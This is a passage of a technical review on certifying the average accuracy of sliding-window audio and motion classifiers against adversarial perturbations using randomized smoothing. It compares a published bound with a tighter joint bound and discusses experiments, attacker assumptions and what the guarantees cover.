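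This distance also limits how much an average can differ between the two distributions. For any quantity g(x) between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a correct prediction, the two averages differ by ∫ g(x)(p(x) − q(x)) dx. This integral is at most the total variation distance, which it equals when g is 1 wherever p is greater than q and 0 everywhere else.

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a perturbation of l2 size s moves the centre of the noise by s without changing its shape. The event that best separates the two clouds of noise is falling on one side of the flat boundary halfway between them. The original cloud has a probability of Φ(s/2σ) of falling on its own side, and the shifted cloud has a probability of Φ(−s/2σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable is less than z standard deviations above its mean. The difference is

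ψ(s) = 2Φ(s/2σ) − 1 = erf(s / (2√2 σ))

where erf is the error function, a standard way of writing the same curve. A perturbation half as large as σ gives ψ = 0.197. The curve starts at zero, rises steeply and then flattens as it approaches 1, so it is concave.

### The proof

Let dⱼ be the size of the change to item j. The proof for the attacker who changes each item once has three steps:

1. **One window.** Replace the clean items in a window with the altered ones, one at a time. Each replacement shifts the noise on one item by dⱼ, so it changes the expected performance by at most ψ(dⱼ). The whole window's performance changes by at most the sum of these terms.
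2. **All windows.** Average over the stream. Each item appears in at most w windows, so the average fall is at most w times the average of the ψ(dⱼ).
3. **The budget.** Because ψ is concave, the average of the ψ(dⱼ) is at most ψ of the average dⱼ, which is at most ψ(ε).

The result is

fall in average performance ≤ w · ψ(ε)

For windows of two items and ε = 0.5σ, expected accuracy falls by at most 2 × 0.197 ≈ 0.395. If the noisy model is right 90 percent of the time without an attack, no attacker within the budget can push its expected accuracy below about 50 percent. The proof for the stronger attacker is almost the same, with the w altered copies of each item counted separately.

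The third step covers an attacker who perturbs some inputs less in order to perturb later ones more. Doubling one perturbation and skipping another can't raise the average of a concave function, so the bound still holds.

The guarantee applies to the average over the random noise, but a real stream has only one noise draw for each prediction. Over an hour with 7,200 predictions, this randomness should change the accuracy by only about one percentage point. The accuracy without an attack also has to come from a labelled test stream.

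Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, had proved the case w = 1, in which the inputs are independent and each belongs to one prediction. They applied it to changes in the colour and brightness of photographs as well as to attacks. A guarantee for an average takes much less computation than separate guarantees for each photograph, because one noisy run on each of 10,000 photographs estimates the average about as precisely as 10,000 runs on one photograph estimate the result for that photograph.

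### The cost of allowing uneven budgets

With w = 1 and ε = 0.5σ, average performance can fall by at most 0.197. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives a bound of 0.117 for an input that the noisy model classifies correctly 90 percent of the time.

Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi attribute the gap mainly to the theorem's use of the clean accuracy, which their bound doesn't use. The theorem also allows a fall of 0.197 when the clean accuracy is about 60 percent, the least favourable value.

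But the two figures also assume different attackers. The 0.117 is for an attacker who changes every input by exactly 0.5σ. If the attacker instead changes only 26 percent of the inputs, each by 1.9σ, the average change is the same. The theorem then allows each changed input to fall from 90 to 27 percent, and the overall fall is 0.166. So more than half of the apparent looseness disappears when both bounds have to cover an attacker who can change some inputs more than others.

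### A tighter bound from the same noise

The published proof adds up a separate penalty for each item in a window, which makes the guarantee looser than necessary. The noise on all w items together is a single higher-dimensional Gaussian, and the following argument treats it that way.

The attacker moves the centre of this larger cloud by √(d₁² + … + d_w²), which is never more than d₁ + … + d_w. One window's performance therefore changes by at most ψ(d₁ + … + d_w). Each item belongs to at most w windows, so the average of these sums over the stream is at most wε, and since ψ is concave,

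fall in average performance ≤ ψ(wε)

This is never larger than w · ψ(ε), because a concave curve that starts at zero grows by at most a factor of w when its input grows by a factor of w. The bound holds for both attackers.

| Items per window (w) | ε/σ | Published bound, w · ψ(ε) | Joint bound, ψ(wε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.383 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.766 | 0.683 |
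| 10 | 0.1 | 0.399 | 0.383 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.19 | 0.866 |
| 15 | 0.1 | 0.598 | 0.547 |

Average performance cannot fall by more than 1, so the published bound gives no guarantee at w = 10 and ε = 0.3σ. The joint bound allows a fall of 0.866, so a model with 95 percent accuracy is still guaranteed only about 8 percent. The experiments used windows of two items, for which the improvement is small. It matters more for streams with heavily overlapping windows, such as those in the wake-word tests in the first section, where a 1.5-second window moved 0.1 seconds at a time and w would be 15.

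*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) combines noise in the same way for image classifiers that process an image in several noisy steps. It shows that the steps together act like a single measurement with less noise, so the classifier can use the result of one step to decide what to do in the next without shrinking its certified radius.

The joint bound can't be smaller without more information about the model. An attacker can change only every w-th item, by wε, so that each window contains exactly one changed item. If the performance in each window depends on that item in the worst possible way, performance falls by exactly ψ(wε).

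The definition of the average matters more than the choice of proof. If the budget limits the root-mean-square change instead of the plain average, large changes use it up faster, and the same argument gives ψ(√w · ε). At w = 10 and ε = 0.3σ, this equals 0.365, compared with 0.866 for the plain average. A limit on the SNR of the whole stream is a root-mean-square budget.

### What the attacker may know about the noise

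The proof fixes the altered items first and then averages over the noise, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows σ and every weight in the model, but not if the attacker knows the random numbers the model draws. An attacker who knew the next draw could run PGD against the model as an ordinary network with a known input. Small devices often compute their random numbers from a formula and a starting value, and the guarantee fails if the attacker can work out that value.

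An attacker who watches the predictions may be able to infer something about the noise the model has already used. This doesn't help the attacker if the model draws fresh noise for every window, because the attacker has to choose the window's contents before the new draw. In that case, both bounds still hold.

To save computation, a model might instead draw noise once for each item and keep it while the item stays in the window. An attacker could then notice that an item had received unlucky noise and perturb the next one more. The published proof doesn't cover this case because it replaces the newest item first, and that item's perturbation may now depend on the noise in older ones. Replacing the oldest item first repairs the proof. Everything earlier is already fixed at each replacement, so the change is still at most ψ(dⱼ) and the bound w · ψ(ε) still holds. This repair doesn't work for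 the joint bound, which requires the whole window's shift to be fixed before any of its noise is drawn.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) studies attackers who react to past noise. A program plays a game and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to everything it observes, while the attacker has a fixed total budget B for the whole game. If the program wins with probability p when no one interferes, it still wins with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) under attack. This is the same formula as for a single image, so seeing past noise does not help the attacker when the total budget is fixed.

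That guarantee weakens as the game gets longer. Suppose p is 0.9 and the attacker changes each observation by 0.05σ, so that B is 0.05σ times the square root of the number of steps. The guaranteed chance of winning is 78 percent after 100 steps and nearly zero after 10,000. For a model with two-item windows, the same change per item lowers average accuracy by at most four percentage points, however long the stream is. An altered item affects a sliding-window classifier only while it is in the window, whereas a bad move early in a game can affect everything after it.

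### Streams of spoken digits and phone movements

Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi tested their bound on both tasks with small convolutional networks that take the raw signal. For speech, they joined Speech Commands clips of the ten digits into longer recordings, with background noise between and underneath the words. The network has 11 output classes, the ten digits and "noise", and the correct label for a window is the class that fills most of it. Each item has 4,000 samples, a quarter of a second at 16 kHz. The smoothing noise has a σ between 0.1 and 0.8.

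For activity recognition, each item has 250 readings from six channels, covering five seconds at 50 readings a second. The researchers standardized the signals and added noise with a σ between 4 and 10. In the main experiments on both tasks, each window has two items.

The paper cites the 2012 release of UCI HAR, but the experiment probably used a different version. The windows in that release are shorter than one item in this experiment. The paper describes long streams with a label for every reading, which fits the raw signals in UCI's later HAPT release. It mentions only the six basic activities and doesn't explain what happened to HAPT's posture changes.

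The attack on models without smoothing is greedy. At each step, the attacker adds up the unused budget and tries up to 15 perturbation sizes on the newest item, from small to large, running 100 steps of PGD for each. It applies the first perturbation that causes an error. If none does, it leaves the item unchanged and keeps the budget for later items. In the other scenario, the attacker searches for a perturbation of the whole window instead.

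This attacker is greedy and saves its budget only when it doesn't yet have enough to cause an error. Suppose an error takes 4 units of budget in each of the first 100 windows and 1 unit in each of the next 100, and the budget averages 0.5 units per window. The greedy attacker causes 12 errors in the first half, which leaves enough budget for only 52 in the second, for a total of 64. An attacker that saved its whole budget for the second half could cause 100 errors. The measured accuracy of the undefended models may therefore be too high.

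The researchers also attacked the smoothed models, and accuracy always stayed above the guarantee. This must happen if the theorem is correct, so the result is mainly a check for mistakes. On the activity data, accuracy came closer to the guarantee when the attacker could change every window separately. The remaining gap could mean that the bound is loose or that the attack is weak.

### Converting the budgets

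Park and colleagues recommend that an audio certificate state which signal the attacker changes, what processing follows and which scale the radius uses. For changes to the waveform, they recommend converting the radius to an SNR. The stream guarantee applies to the raw waveform, which settles the first two points, but its budgets are l2 norms per item. The table converts a budget of 0.5σ, at which average accuracy can fall by at most 0.395, to an SNR. The conversion assumes that the attacker spreads the change evenly and that speech has an RMS level of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

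| Task | σ | SNR of the smoothing noise | Certified change per number | SNR of the certified change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 0.1 | 0 dB | 0.0008 | 42 dB |
| Spoken digits | 0.8 | −18 dB | 0.0063 | 24 dB |
| Activities | 4 | −12 dB | 0.05 | 26 dB |
| Activities | 10 | −20 dB | 0.13 | 18 dB |

The paper gives the audio range as 0 to 1. If the researchers rescaled ordinary audio to fit that range, the speech has half the amplitude and every speech SNR is 6 dB lower.

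These budgets are much larger than those of the other speech certificates. The attacks on VIC-KD's small keyword spotters changed each sample by up to 0.0015, which is more than either PROVER or the waveform smoothing tested by Park and colleagues can certify. A change of 0.0015 to every sample lowers average accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points when σ = 0.8, but the bound rises to 73 points when σ = 0.1. The guarantee covers realistic attacks mainly because the smoothing noise is so loud, so its usefulness depends on how well a network performs in that noise.

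The stream guarantee also protects less than the other certificates, because it allows any individual prediction to change. PROVER, for example, proves that a particular word keeps its label.

### What survives the noise

A network doesn't have to recover each reading to classify a motion window, even when the noise is four to ten times as large as the signal and a plot of the window would look like pure noise. Averaging 500 readings from one channel reduces the noise to 0.18 when σ is 4 and to 0.45 when σ is 10. Lying down moves gravity to a different axis of the phone, which changes some of these averages by far more than that.

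Total variation also limits accuracy. If a window contains one of two equally likely known signals that are an l2 distance D apart, no method can identify the right one more than Φ(D/2σ) of the time. The next table uses this formula to give the highest possible accuracy, in percent, for windows of 3,000 numbers (two items of 1,500).

| Typical difference per reading, in standard deviations | σ = 4 | σ = 10 |
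|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 0.3 | 98 | 79 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 61 |

Only large differences remain detectable under the loudest noise. A real network will do worse than these ceilings, because it has neither an exact template of a person's walk nor the exact position of each step in the window. Walking and climbing stairs are therefore likely to be much harder to separate than lying and standing. Average accuracy over six activities can hide this difficulty, particularly if the stream contains long periods of rest.

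The same formula describes the basic tradeoff in smoothing. The noise must blur changes of size ε but leave differences of size D detectable, so the method works only when D is many times larger than ε.

Speech is probably affected more. In the wake-word tests described earlier, the best detector found 57 percent of phrases at −5 dB, and the smoothing noise reaches −18 dB. The comparison is a little unfair because Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly up to 8 kHz, and a network can learn to ignore the frequencies above those that carry most of the speech. Still, the loudest settings can help only if the network stays accurate enough under the noise to remain useful after an attack lowers its accuracy further.

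The paper also plots, for each budget, the certificate from whichever σ gives the highest value. A device has to use a single σ, chosen before the attacker's strength is known, so its guarantee can match that curve at some budgets but will usually fall below it at others.

### Are longer windows less robust?

Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi conclude that models with smaller windows are more robust, citing their plots for different window sizes. But the plots show certificates, which are calculated from a formula that contains the window size w. A larger upper limit on the damage doesn't prove that the damage itself is larger. For example, a network that receives ten items and ignores nine is exactly as robust as a network that receives one, yet its bound is ten times as large.

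A longer window can also help. Suppose each item is a single number equal to σ, the model adds noise of standard deviation σ, and it reports walking when the average of the window is above zero. The attacker lowers the numbers by σ/4 on average and spreads this reduction over time in the way that does the most damage.

| Items per window | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under the worst attack | Guaranteed by the published bound | Guaranteed by the joint bound |
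|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 75% | 74% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 84% | 0.4% | 21% |

The model with the longer window loses 16 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 9 for the shorter window, but it starts so much higher that it remains more accurate. Averaging ten items cancels much of the noise. Neither bound accounts for this, because neither depends on what the model computes. The evidence supports the narrower claim that this method can prove more about models with short windows.

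### Average accuracy and rare keywords

A guarantee about average accuracy gives little assurance that a system will detect a wake word that someone speaks a few times a day. If keywords fill 1 percent of the windows, an attacker could suppress all of them and lower average accuracy by only one percentage point. The digit streams have a milder form of this problem, since noise is one of the 11 classes and separates the words.

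The joint argument can be restricted to the windows that contain a keyword. If these make up a share κ of all windows and the attacker uses the whole budget on them, the share of keywords detected falls by at most ψ(wε/κ). With w = 2 and κ = 0.01, guaranteeing a fall of less than 20 percentage points requires a budget of at most 0.0025σ. At the same budget, average accuracy is guaranteed to fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, which sounds far more reassuring even though the attack is the same.

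The guarantee suits activity recognition better than wake-word detection, because every window has an activity to recognize and users often want totals, such as minutes spent walking. But a fall detector would have the same difficulty as a wake-word detector.

### Other certificates for streams

No later work appears to have tightened the stream bound. The most closely related papers prove different guarantees. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) bounds the long-run average loss caused by an attacker who adapts over time, but that attacker corrupts the data a model keeps learning from, not the input to a trained model.

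*Fortifying Time Series*, the work on anomaly detectors that allows for shifts in timing, uses a sliding window but certifies each window separately. It converts the radius of an l2 certificate into a distance under dynamic time warping. The conversion seems to give radii that are too large. For example, a window of 100 readings might alternate between 0 and 0.2, with a certified l2 radius of 2.5 and an alignment that may shift readings by one place. The published formula then gives a warping radius of 1.31. Changing each 0 to just over 0.25 and each 0.2 to just under −0.05 takes the window outside the l2 radius, but its warping distance from the original is only about 0.61. The converted certificate shouldn't cover this altered window, because the l2 certificate doesn't.

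Certificates for single windows can also be combined into a guarantee for a stream by counting how many windows the attacker can break within a fixed perturbation budget. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) develops this idea for models that make many predictions from one input. When two predictions depend on separate parts of the input, the attacker has to divide the budget between them to break both. In a stream with two-item windows, each window shares an item only with the one before and the one after, so a large perturbation in one place can't break predictions throughout the stream.

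In the simplest version, the perturbations across t windows have a total size of at most wtε. If every window has a certified radius r, changing a prediction takes a perturbation of at least r, so at most a share wε/r of the predictions can change. Smoothing with 10,000 runs gives a radius of at most 3.2σ. At that radius, with w = 2 and ε = 0.5σ, the fall is at most 0.31, compared with 0.383 from the joint bound and a single run. The vote gives the better guarantee only if the radius is above 2.6σ, which requires the network to be right on at least 99.5 percent of the noisy copies. A device would therefore do 10,000 times the work to improve the guarantee by about seven percentage points, although the vote would probably also raise its accuracy when no one is attacking.
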